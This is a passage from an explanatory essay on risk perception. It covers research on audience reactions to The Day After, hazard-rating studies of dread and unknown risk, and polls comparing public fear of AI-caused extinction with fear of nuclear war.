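The clearest change was that people said they spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the broadcast. Feldman and Sigelman found that this was especially true of less educated viewers. The increase faded after several weeks. Schofield and Pavelchak found the increase both in people who had seen the film and in those who had not, and Oskamp and colleagues attributed it to the media coverage in general. People who read newspaper articles about nuclear war or talked about it with others also tended to think about it more.

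Feldman and Sigelman found that people were considerably more pessimistic after the film about shelters, medical care, food, public order, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country, and so did Oskamp's team. Adams found no change in how severe people thought a war would be. These results are compatible, because someone who already expected a catastrophe could still learn from the film that hospitals would be useless.

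In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) measured fear more directly. They gave 37 viewers a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, just before and just after the film. Nineteen watched in a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. The average score rose from 40.9 to 54.7, and scores for depression and hostility rose too. Three days later the researchers heard back from 19 of the 37 viewers. These viewers' average anxiety had been 43.8 before the film and 55.5 just after it, and had now fallen to 42.2.

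The sample is tiny and most of the viewers had answered a public notice, so the exact numbers matter little. But the study illustrates a problem with using a reaction to a film as a measure of felt risk. Daniel and his co-authors compared their results with an older experiment in which male students watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. The students' anxiety rose by 14 points, compared with 11 for the 13 men who completed the same measure for *The Day After*. Daniel and his co-authors suggested that people may have defended themselves psychologically against the larger horror, or that a workshop accident seemed closer to everyday life. The larger rise doesn't mean that the students considered woodworking a greater danger than nuclear war. Much of the anxiety was probably about what was on the screen.

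However, Oskamp and colleagues found that the film's emotional impact lasted at least a couple of weeks. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents felt more hopeless about nuclear war and had less desire to survive one, whether or not they had watched the film. The film and the controversy around it seem to have brought people's feelings somewhat closer to their stated beliefs, but only for a while.

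A documentary about the real bombings had similar effects in 1970, when Granberg and Faye studied viewers of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, made from footage shot in the two cities. The film made viewers more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences. Fiske found the similarity striking. This similarity makes it less likely that the 1983 results were due only to ABC's publicity or to the tensions of that autumn.

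### Policy, probability and action

More than a dozen studies tested whether *The Day After* changed what people wanted the government to do, and Fiske found that none had detected a change. They used national, local and classroom samples and questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast. Adams, for instance, found no change in support for a mutual freeze or in opposition to unilateral disarmament. A survey the size of Adams's would miss a shift of five percentage points more often than not, so it can't rule out a small effect by itself. It is more persuasive that so many studies found no change.

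The one significant change Adams found was in President Ronald Reagan's favour. Interviewers asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in *Before and after the day after*, a later article on the survey. The film may not have caused all of the change, because as soon as it ended, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had long rested on that fact.

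The lack of change in policy views has ordinary explanations. Most Americans already supported the mutual freeze, so support had limited room to grow, and the film did not discuss the freeze. Viewers could also interpret the film to fit opinions they already had. Overpeck describes a news programme that interviewed two politically active families about the film. The family that favoured a freeze thought the film would shake people out of their complacency, while the family that favoured deterrence thought it was propaganda. Since the 1940s, researchers had found that the media mostly reinforce existing political preferences, a pattern they called minimal effects.

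The evidence is against a large, general rise in the perceived likelihood of war after the film, but it isn't unanimous. Adams found no change on the night of the broadcast, and Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no impact on this perception. One poll that Overpeck cites found that more people thought war unlikely after watching. But Schofield and Pavelchak reported in 1989 that their respondents' estimates of the probability had changed and that their sense of efficacy had fallen, although Fiske, who had used the pair's earlier reports, listed both as unchanged. Schofield and Pavelchak argued that polls about government policy had misleadingly suggested that the film had no effect. There was also no wider surge of alarm. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film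 appeared.

Viewers could reasonably have left their estimates of the chance of nuclear war unchanged. A drama about the aftermath of a war contains almost no evidence about whether the war will happen. A viewer who put the chance at one in three beforehand had little reason to raise it to one in two afterwards, though she might have had good reason to feel worse about the same odds.

Few people acted. ABC reported about 1,000 calls to its switchboards, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and the hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. The White House needed a day to count its calls, but neither Fiske nor Crossen and colleagues found signs of mass protest. Some people did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, people were more likely after the film to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if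 they had watched it. These were only stated intentions, however, and the same people had become less confident that their actions would help.

That combination may explain why more fear did not lead to more activism. Powell draws on Diamond and Bachman's analysis of surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. It separated "concern", frequent worry about nuclear war, from "despair", the belief that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more inclined to take part in politics, and despairing students less. *The Day After* seems to have increased both, so their effects on action could have partly cancelled out. Fear may also affect people differently. In an experiment for the Connecticut dissertation, frightening messages about nuclear arms increased activism among women and reduced it among men.

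### Does fear need a Hiroshima?

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Flying can seem more dangerous after news of a plane crash, for instance. Some writers use this heuristic to explain why nuclear war might frighten people more than AI does. Anyone can picture Hiroshima, but no AI catastrophe on that scale has happened. The incidents of 2026 in which AI models broke into outside companies' computer systems looked nothing like a destroyed city.

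Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, partly because extinction was the weakest theme in their own test of messages. *The Day After* is an awkward case for them because they believe this story about mass death succeeded in changing public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They answer that nuclear war was already concrete in 1983, since schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia. Campaigners could therefore rely on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, whereas an AI takeover has no such connection to anyone's experience.

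They are right that the film made nuclear war more salient, at least for some weeks, but studies from the time contradict them on public opinion about policy. The film did not mobilise the public either, so much of the puzzle they set out to solve disappears. They present their use of these psychological theories as an inference and say that nobody has tested the theories directly on messages about AI.

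Wartime memories also explain the American evidence poorly. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the Second World War, and few of the older ones had been in a bombed city. If such memories had given the film its force, older viewers should have responded most. But in Oskamp's study, the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from it. The argument may work better for Germany or Japan, where such memories were common, but these studies did not cover those countries.

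Photographs of Hiroshima were as available in 1969 as in 1959, yet Boyer showed that public concern about nuclear weapons collapsed between those years. When Granberg and Faye's viewers watched footage of the actual victims, they became anxious but did not change their views on policy. A precedent may be necessary for a danger to feel real, but it is not enough to keep people worried or to make them act.

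A film may not need a real precedent such as Hiroshima to change beliefs. In 2004 Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, ran three national surveys around *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about a sudden climate collapse that no living person had experienced. He told The State of SIE, a publication about entertainment with a social purpose, that the film significantly affected viewers' beliefs about climate change and how risky they thought it was. Cinema audiences are more self-selected than television audiences, so the comparison with *The Day After* is loose. The films' effects may have differed because Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for almost forty years by 1983, whereas abrupt climate change was new to most people in 2004. If so, the unfamiliarity of AI catastrophe might give a good film more room to change minds, contrary to the argument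 from Hiroshima.

### The viewer who could do something

Defenders of the film's influence can argue that persuading Reagan was enough. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) lists the film among the events of autumn 1983 that led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. ABC 17 News, a Missouri television station, cites a book by the media scholar David Craig whose subtitle credits the film with helping to end the Cold War.

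Overpeck is more sceptical. He notes that after watching the film, Reagan resolved to keep a deterrent and make sure that a nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know." He did order faster work on his planned missile defence system, once he realised that some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war could be won. But he still went ahead and placed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck sees no immediately noticeable effect of the film on his foreign policy.

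The film may have had a slower influence, but it is hard to separate from other causes. In the month it aired, Soviet commanders came close to mistaking a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a real attack. Military History Now also describes Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist whose staff had kept his views quiet. If that is right, the film may have strengthened a conviction he already held, much as it did for the two families on the news.

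Even a large effect on Reagan would be very weak evidence of what the public believed. It would also lend little support to Trippenbach and colleagues' plan, which relies on public demand to move politicians, because the film would have moved Reagan without that demand. Unlike most of the other 100 million viewers, Reagan could order a change in policy himself.

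## Hazard-rating studies: why some technologies are dreaded more than others

In hazard-rating studies, people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, and psychologists look for what the frightening ones have in common. The studies of *The Day After*, by contrast, followed reactions to a single hazard over a few weeks. Hazard-rating research began in the 1970s, when public opposition to some technologies seemed out of proportion to the number of people they killed. Researchers now collect similar ratings for AI.

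### How ratings become a map

Hazard-rating studies began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 used accident statistics to infer from people's behaviour how much danger society accepts. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them, as with food preservatives, if the benefit is the same. Starr had to assume that society had already found a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error.

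Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked members of the League of Women Voters (a civic group) in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, using the same list and nearly the same questions.

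Each participant first judged either the risks alone or the benefits alone of all 30 items. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. They then rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Five of the scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

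The researchers average everyone's answers, which leaves nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the nine overlap, since hazards that people call voluntary also tend to be ones they call controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying numbers from which one can approximately rebuild all the ratings. With two factors, and with every scale converted to a common unit, the model is

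average rating of hazard h on scale j ≈ (aⱼ × Dₕ) + (bⱼ × Uₕ).

Dₕ and Uₕ are the hazard's own scores and its coordinates on a map. The loadings aⱼ and bⱼ describe how strongly each scale is associated with each factor and are the same for every hazard. In 2013 the dread scale loaded at 0.90 on one factor, and the scale from one-at-a-time to mass death loaded at 0.85. Lack of knowledge among the people exposed loaded at 0.98 on the other. Researchers choose the factors' names once they see which scales load heavily on each, and they usually call these two dread risk and unknown risk. The two factors together accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

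Dread risk is usually described as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable, which fits the later studies better than the first one. In that 1978 study, hazards rated as involuntary and uncontrollable also tended to be rated as new and poorly understood, and Fischhoff and colleagues called this factor "technological risk". The other factor, "severity", mainly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal. The ranking of hazards has changed less than the factors have. The 1978 and 2013 rankings by perceived risk had a correlation of 0.83, and handguns, nuclear power and smoking ranked highest in 2013.

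Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed annual deaths. Lay people could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked to, so ignorance of the numbers does not explain their disagreement with experts. When asked about "risk", they also considered factors such as the potential for disaster and the threat to future generations.

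Unknown risk predicts perceived risk less reliably than dread does. In the 2013 data, when two hazards were equally dreaded, people tended to rate the less understood one as less risky. Thirty hazards are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that people will judge AI dangerous just because it is new and hard to understand.

### Nuclear war, fallout and reactors are different points on the map

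The 1978 list included nuclear power, which stood out on both dread and unknown risk, but no weapons. The best-known map, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), covers 81 hazards and has separate entries for nuclear war, weapons fallout and reactor accidents. All three score very high on dread. Fallout and reactor accidents also score high on unknown risk, but nuclear war is near the middle, slightly towards the known end. This makes sense, because radiation is invisible and may take years to kill, while people understand what a nuclear explosion does. Popular accounts often miss this difference and put everything nuclear in the corner of the map where dread and unknown risk are both high.

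A hazard's position can also change. By 2013 nuclear power ranked only tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, though it still had the highest rating for dread. The two samples were small and differed in many ways, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Findings about reactors may not apply to weapons, though people may still connect the two. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar various hazards seemed, and speculated that the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war had fuelled the debate about reactors. But Hutchinson found that people judged nuclear power quite similar to other electric power, perhaps because both produce electricity. The comparison people make may depend on what else is on the list they are given.

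High dread ratings are compatible with the calm that Susan Fiske described among Americans in the 1980s. On the dread scale, respondents judge whether a risk is one that "people have learned to live with" or one that people dread at gut level. Because the question is about people in general, respondents can answer it correctly without feeling any dread themselves, so the scale is closer to a measure of professed belief than of felt risk. Someone who seldom thinks about nuclear war could sincerely give it the highest possible score.

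None of the nine scales measures how likely people think a disaster is. The only scale that mentions likelihood is about how likely death is once something has gone wrong. Two people could rate nuclear war identically on all nine scales even if one gave it a one in three chance and the other one in a thousand. Some later writers nevertheless read the map as if it included the likelihood of a disaster. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, describe unknown risk as an assessment of probabilities, and give the example that people dread nuclear war but think it relatively unlikely.

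### Judging by feeling, and neglecting probability

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who see a technology as more beneficial tend to see it as less risky, and that both judgments follow how good or bad they feel about it. Slovic and his colleagues called this use of one overall feeling to judge both risk and benefit the affect heuristic. In reality, high risk and high benefit often go together, since society has little reason to keep something that is dangerous and useless.

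In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether a feeling about a technology connects people's judgments of its risks and benefits. When people had less time to reason, their ratings of risk and benefit were more negatively correlated. In another experiment, people who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. This supports the idea that a feeling connects the two judgments, though participants might also have inferred that a very useful technology has probably had more safety work.

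The hazard ratings are less favourable to the theory. Average risk and average benefit were almost unrelated across the 30 items in 2013, and the 1978 study found no relation either. The design may explain this. Different people rated risks and benefits, and each group was told to ignore what the other was rating, so the comparison could miss the effect of an individual's liking or disliking a technology. But if whole populations liked and disliked the same technologies, those rated riskier should have been rated less beneficial even by separate groups.

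George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a broader theory, "risk as feelings", in 2001. The affect heuristic describes how feelings influence judgments about risk. Loewenstein's group argued that feelings can also bypass judgment and drive behaviour directly, and that they respond to things such as how immediate a danger is. On this theory, someone could easily think nuclear war quite likely but feel little about it, because a war at some unknown date is not immediate.

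Feelings also seem to respond weakly to probability. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. For the same chances of losing $20 in cash, the median answers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical, but the contrast with cash suggests that people can use probabilities but do so less when the outcome arouses emotion, a tendency called probability neglect.

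Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, summarise research in which feelings about a hazard and its perceived severity predicted its overall risk rating more consistently than its perceived probability did. In their experiment with 1,352 people, asking about probability first moved ratings of feeling and severity towards the probability ratings, which did not change with question order. A survey that asks about the chance of a catastrophe before asking about worry may therefore make the two look more consistent than they usually are.

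Probability neglect, or insensitivity to how likely an outcome is, can produce too much fear or too little. Critics of public alarm about AI sometimes cite it because even a tiny chance of something as terrible as extinction might frighten people. But if a 1% chance of a vivid harm feels almost as bad as a 99% chance, a one-in-three chance of something abstract may feel almost as harmless as no chance at all. To predict whether people will fear a risk too much or too little, one needs to know how vivid the outcome is.

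A vivid danger can change people's behaviour when they can easily do something about it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying for about a year and drove instead, although driving is more dangerous. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that this caused 1,595 additional road deaths. The people who told Fiske's researchers that they expected to die in a nuclear war had no similarly simple step they could take on their own.

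McNamara and colleagues suggest that evolution could have favoured dread of disasters that kill many people at once. In their model, a gene influences how people respond to risk. Deaths that strike its carriers independently reduce the gene's long-run growth in proportion to their number. A catastrophe that kills a fraction p of the carriers at once does more damage for the same average number of deaths, by a factor of

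α = −ln(1 − p) / p.

If the catastrophe kills 60% of the carriers, α is about 1.5. As the share killed, p, approaches 1, α grows without limit, so the model gives the greatest weight to a disaster that leaves nobody alive. This fits badly with the finding that Americans who expected nuclear war to kill everyone rarely worried about it. An inherited fear of mass death might still exist but need a visible trigger, such as a storm or a burning tower. The model shows only that natural selection could have produced such a fear, and the authors acknowledge that the result depends on how early humans moved between groups.

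### How people rate AI

The fullest comparison of public and expert ratings of AI comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of whom also lived in Germany. Each participant saw 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

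The experts expected more of these developments to happen than the public did. On average, they also saw less risk (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5). Both groups gave negative ratings for overall value, averaging −4 among experts and −20 among the public, though these averages depend on which scenarios the researchers included.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to a person's overall judgment. For the public the result was roughly

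value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit,

so benefits counted for about twice as much as risks. Among experts they counted for about three times as much, mainly because the experts gave risk less weight. These figures compare people with one another. When the researchers compared scenarios instead, the public's weights were 0.50 for risk and 0.71 for benefit, a ratio of only 1.4.

Benefits may carry more weight than risks partly because of the questions asked. Asking whether something is "useful" is close to asking whether it is "positive", and people's answers to the two correlated at 0.87. The finding suggests that someone who considers AI useful will probably have a favourable opinion of it despite seeing risks, but it doesn't show that the public cares twice as much about AI's benefits as about its risks.

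*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the public sample, found no significant relation between how likely people considered a scenario and the overall value they gave it. Participants were supposed to judge the value as if the scenario had come true, so likelihood should make no difference and the result is not probability neglect.

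The scenarios include one in which AI "destroys humanity", and the public's answers to it are strange:

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
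| creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |

On average, Germans rated AI supervising their private lives as worse than AI destroying humanity, and AI art as less useful than extinction. These averages should not be taken literally. Some respondents may have let how unlikely extinction seemed affect their answers, although the question about value told them to assume it would happen. Others may have chosen a middling answer because they could not take the scenario seriously. The experts thought extinction far less likely than the public did, rating its likelihood at −76, but still rated its value at −81. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, but the gap between their value rating and the public's is too large to be an accident of sampling.

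Rating scales that work for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars may therefore not work for extinction. A low rating for extinction in a list of applications is weak evidence that people are unconcerned about it, and direct poll questions about extinction from AI are a better source. Brauner and colleagues also did not use the nine scales of the original studies, so their data can't be used to place AI on the map of dread and unknown risk. AI would probably need several points on that map, as the nuclear hazards do, because a chatbot is familiar and people choose to use it, while an AI that nobody can control would be involuntary and catastrophic almost by definition.

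Fear of particular uses of AI varies between countries. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) surveyed 500 people in each country about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were the most or second-most feared of the six roles in every country.

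Dong and colleagues attributed these fears to a mismatch between the qualities a job requires and those people think AI could have. Participants rated how much a good judge or doctor needs each of eight qualities, such as warmth and fairness, and how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential. People tended to be more afraid when they thought AI fell short on more of the qualities. This fear differs from the dread of mass death, and an AI that met every requirement for a doctor could still worry people who expect AI to escape human control. American results on fear of AI may not apply elsewhere, since the United States was among the most fearful of the 20 countries.

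### Does daily usefulness make AI feel safer?

The main supposed benefit of nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means that a war does not happen. AI, by contrast, is useful in everyday life, which may lead many people to like it, and the affect heuristic implies that they would then see it as less dangerous. If so, people who say they are worried about AI may feel even less worry than their grandparents felt about the bomb.

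Some of the German results fit this idea. Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI saw much less risk, with a correlation of −0.64. The experts, who presumably use AI more than most people, also saw less risk than the public did. But both findings are correlations. Fear may keep people from using AI, and optimists may be more likely to become AI experts.

The hypothesis also requires that liking AI products makes an AI catastrophe seem less risky. The public rated the personal risk from AI as a helper in daily tasks at only 2, and the risk from AI beyond human control at 57. People apparently can like an AI assistant and still see danger in the technology behind it. The hypothesis could still be true, because the rating of 57 might have been higher if nobody had found AI useful.

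The 2013 ratings of older technologies suggest that usefulness alone does not remove dread. Nuclear power scored 58 for benefit, well above the average of 42, yet it was the most dreaded item on the list. Surgery ranked second for both benefit and dread. People did not dread smoking much, although they rated it the least beneficial item and one of the riskiest. They rated cars as both useful and risky but felt little dread of them.

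Familiarity explains why people dread smoking and cars less than other hazards better than usefulness does. People see both every day, usually without anything going wrong, and have some control over both. Electricity from a reactor is useful every day too, but it looks like any other electricity, so using it doesn't make people familiar with reactors. If familiarity is what reduces dread, even people who find AI useless or irritating should grow calmer as they get used to it. But daily use could make people more fearful if it shows them how capable AI is becoming.

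Dong and colleagues compared fear of AI in each country with an index of how much the country has adopted, funded and developed AI, and found no significant relation for any of the six jobs. The United States ranks first on the index and was among the most fearful countries. But twenty countries are too few to detect a modest effect, and the index does not measure how much ordinary people use AI.

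An experiment could test the hypothesis much better. Researchers could find people who rarely use AI, give a random half of them free access and practical help for six months, and question both groups before and after. They would need to ask about everyday harms, such as wrong answers and lost privacy, separately from catastrophe. They should also ask both how often people worry and how likely they think a disaster is. If usefulness lowers felt risk, worry about catastrophe should fall most among those who came to find AI most helpful, even if their estimate of its probability stayed the same. If people worried less only about everyday harms, that would suggest they had just learned what the product does.

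A shorter experiment could follow Finucane's design and tell a random group about AI's medical benefits without mentioning its dangers. If their estimate of the chance of extinction fell, their feelings about AI would have lowered it more than the information justified. Repeating the experiment with nuclear weapons and the benefits of deterrence would show whether a benefit has to be tangible to have this effect.

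### Averages, individuals and social groups

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the two factors explain average ratings of hazards much better than they explain why one person is more afraid than another. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people before the analysis begins. Suppose the differences between hazards that everyone agrees on have a variance of S, and individual disagreement adds a variance of P. If the factors capture everything people agree on, they explain

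S / (S + P) of individual ratings, but S / (S + P/n) of the averages of n people.

If the variance people share is S = 1 and the variance particular to each person is P = 4, the shared part makes up 20% of the variance in individual ratings but 95% of the variance in averages across 75 people. A map of the averages can therefore look impressive even when people disagree a great deal. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaging probably makes each person's judgments look more consistent than they are.

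The survey of 20 countries shows this problem in real data. The match between AI's perceived qualities and a job's requirements explained 0.4% of the variation in individual fears. It explained 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and jobs, and about 15% after the researchers accounted for some jobs being feared more than others everywhere. The theory may help a government predict how its population will react to AI doctors, but it is almost no use for predicting how afraid a particular patient will be.

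The gap between professed and felt risk exists within individuals, so a map of average ratings cannot show it. If a population rates nuclear war as dreadful and reports little worry, the same people may have given both answers, or different people may have given each.

Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which Tiemann and Tiemann sorted individuals by how they saw risks and benefits. "Polarized" people saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous, as the affect heuristic would predict. "Trade-off" people saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Others focused mainly on risks or mainly on benefits. If these types still exist, daily use of AI might make polarized people less worried about it but have little effect on how trade-off people see its dangers.

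The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in 1982. They argued that the rating studies focus on individual psychology and ignore the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. According to their cultural theory, groups emphasise the dangers that support their view of how people should live together. People who distrust inequality and big companies tend to fear industrial technology, while people who value order and authority tend to fear crime and disobedience. On this account, someone's fear of AI depends less on how catastrophic it seems than on who builds it and whose power it would increase.

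Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful even if it cannot resolve every question. The two approaches are compatible, since a person's social group could influence how involuntary or unfair a hazard seems. But they make different predictions about what happens when a technology changes owners. If the government took over an AI company without changing its products or how dangerous they were, cultural theory would predict that some groups would become more afraid and others less.

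Castelo and Ward surveyed 400 Americans and found that more conservative people saw somewhat more risk in AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars. For AI in general, the relation was weak and not statistically significant. Conservatism, age, sex, education and income together explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk for medical AI and 11% for driverless cars. The survey predates the chatbots that made AI an everyday product, so the political divide may have changed since.

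Dong and colleagues tested several standard measures of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and found that none was significantly related to fear of AI. This is only weak evidence against cultural theory, because Douglas and Wildavsky were mainly interested in groups within a society. A fairer test would measure people's views on authority and equality in the same survey as the nine hazard scales, and check whether those views or the scales better predict how often each person worries about AI.

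## Surveys that ask about AI and nuclear war side by side

The hazard-rating studies of nuclear weapons and of AI used different scales and questioned different people, so their scores do not show which the public fears more. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of leading figures in AI signed it. Pollsters have since asked the public about that statement, along with other questions that cover both dangers.

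### Agreeing with the statement

Most Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI. In a first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In a second survey, 31% disagreed.

These figures are a weak guide to how dangerous people think AI is. The sentence is about priorities, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still endorse it because they believe even a small chance deserves attention. The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may take it to mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, and others only that AI belongs on a list of global dangers.

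In the second survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the roughly 340 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. In 23% of comments people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they wrote that AI was not a threat yet. Others wrote that humans would stay in control (9%), that AI had benefits (9%), or that AI was incapable of such harm, often because it has no feelings or consciousness (5%). Some comments contained more than one theme.

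Many people objected to the comparison itself. "It's not nuclear war bad," wrote one. Another thought the risks of AI worth considering, "but not to that extreme." These people disagreed with the statement without dismissing the danger, so the share who disagreed is probably larger than the share of Americans who think AI is safe.

The comments about timing are more puzzling. Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needed to make AI a priority in 2023 because it could not cause extinction that year. That follows only if there will be time to respond later, which few of them argued. One respondent contrasted AI with dangers that were "actively happening", although nuclear war was not happening either. Perhaps nuclear war seems present because the weapons already exist, while an AI capable of killing everyone would first have to be built.

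### How the form of the question changes the gap

YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,000 American citizens in April 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, one at a time. The same month Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause from a short list. In two later polls, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), people could choose up to three causes from a longer list. Nuclear weapons or nuclear war came out ahead of AI every time, but by very different margins:

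| Poll | Question | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Is it at least somewhat likely to end humanity? | 70% | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Are you at least somewhat concerned that it will? | 66% | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which one cause is most likely? | 42% | 4% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which causes are most likely? (up to three) | 55% | 16% |
| YouGov, September 2025 | Which causes are most likely? (up to three) | 51% | 12% |

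Nuclear weapons led AI by about three to two when people rated each danger separately, but nuclear war led by ten to one when they had to pick one. The same population can give both results. Suppose everyone gives nuclear war a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 15% chance. Everyone will then pick nuclear war as the most likely cause, although they all think AI is very dangerous. The 4% figure for AI in the Rethink Priorities poll is therefore poor evidence that Americans dismissed the risk.

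Rating questions have the opposite weakness, because people can call every threat likely. In 2023 a quarter of Americans rated an alien invasion as at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov let people choose no more than three causes in 2025, only 2% chose aliens. Some of the 44% who called extinction from AI likely may have agreed just as easily.

The rating for AI does not seem to depend much on the questions asked before it. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about extinction from AI, after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The second poll also found 46%, although it left out the question about intelligence, moved the one about the letter to the end, and let people say that extinction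 from AI was impossible.

A list with a limited number of choices can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so more Democrats had one fewer choice left for other causes. When a 2026 question asked about AI alone, liberals were more likely than conservatives to be concerned (61% compared with 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

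The figures for both technologies change with the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons named nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that this had risen to 61%. The figures for every other cause were practically unchanged, so the rise did not reflect a general increase in pessimism. In 2016, 5% named robots or AI. That figure rose by ten points in 2023, which YouGov (2023) linked to the spread of programs such as ChatGPT and to experts' warnings. The nuclear figure rose because the war made a nuclear attack more likely, whereas the new AI programs and the public argument about them gave people some evidence of what AI could do but no example of it causing a catastrophe.

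People can also become much more worried about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, but nuclear war still led AI by about 39 points in both of the later 2025 polls.

### What people name without a list

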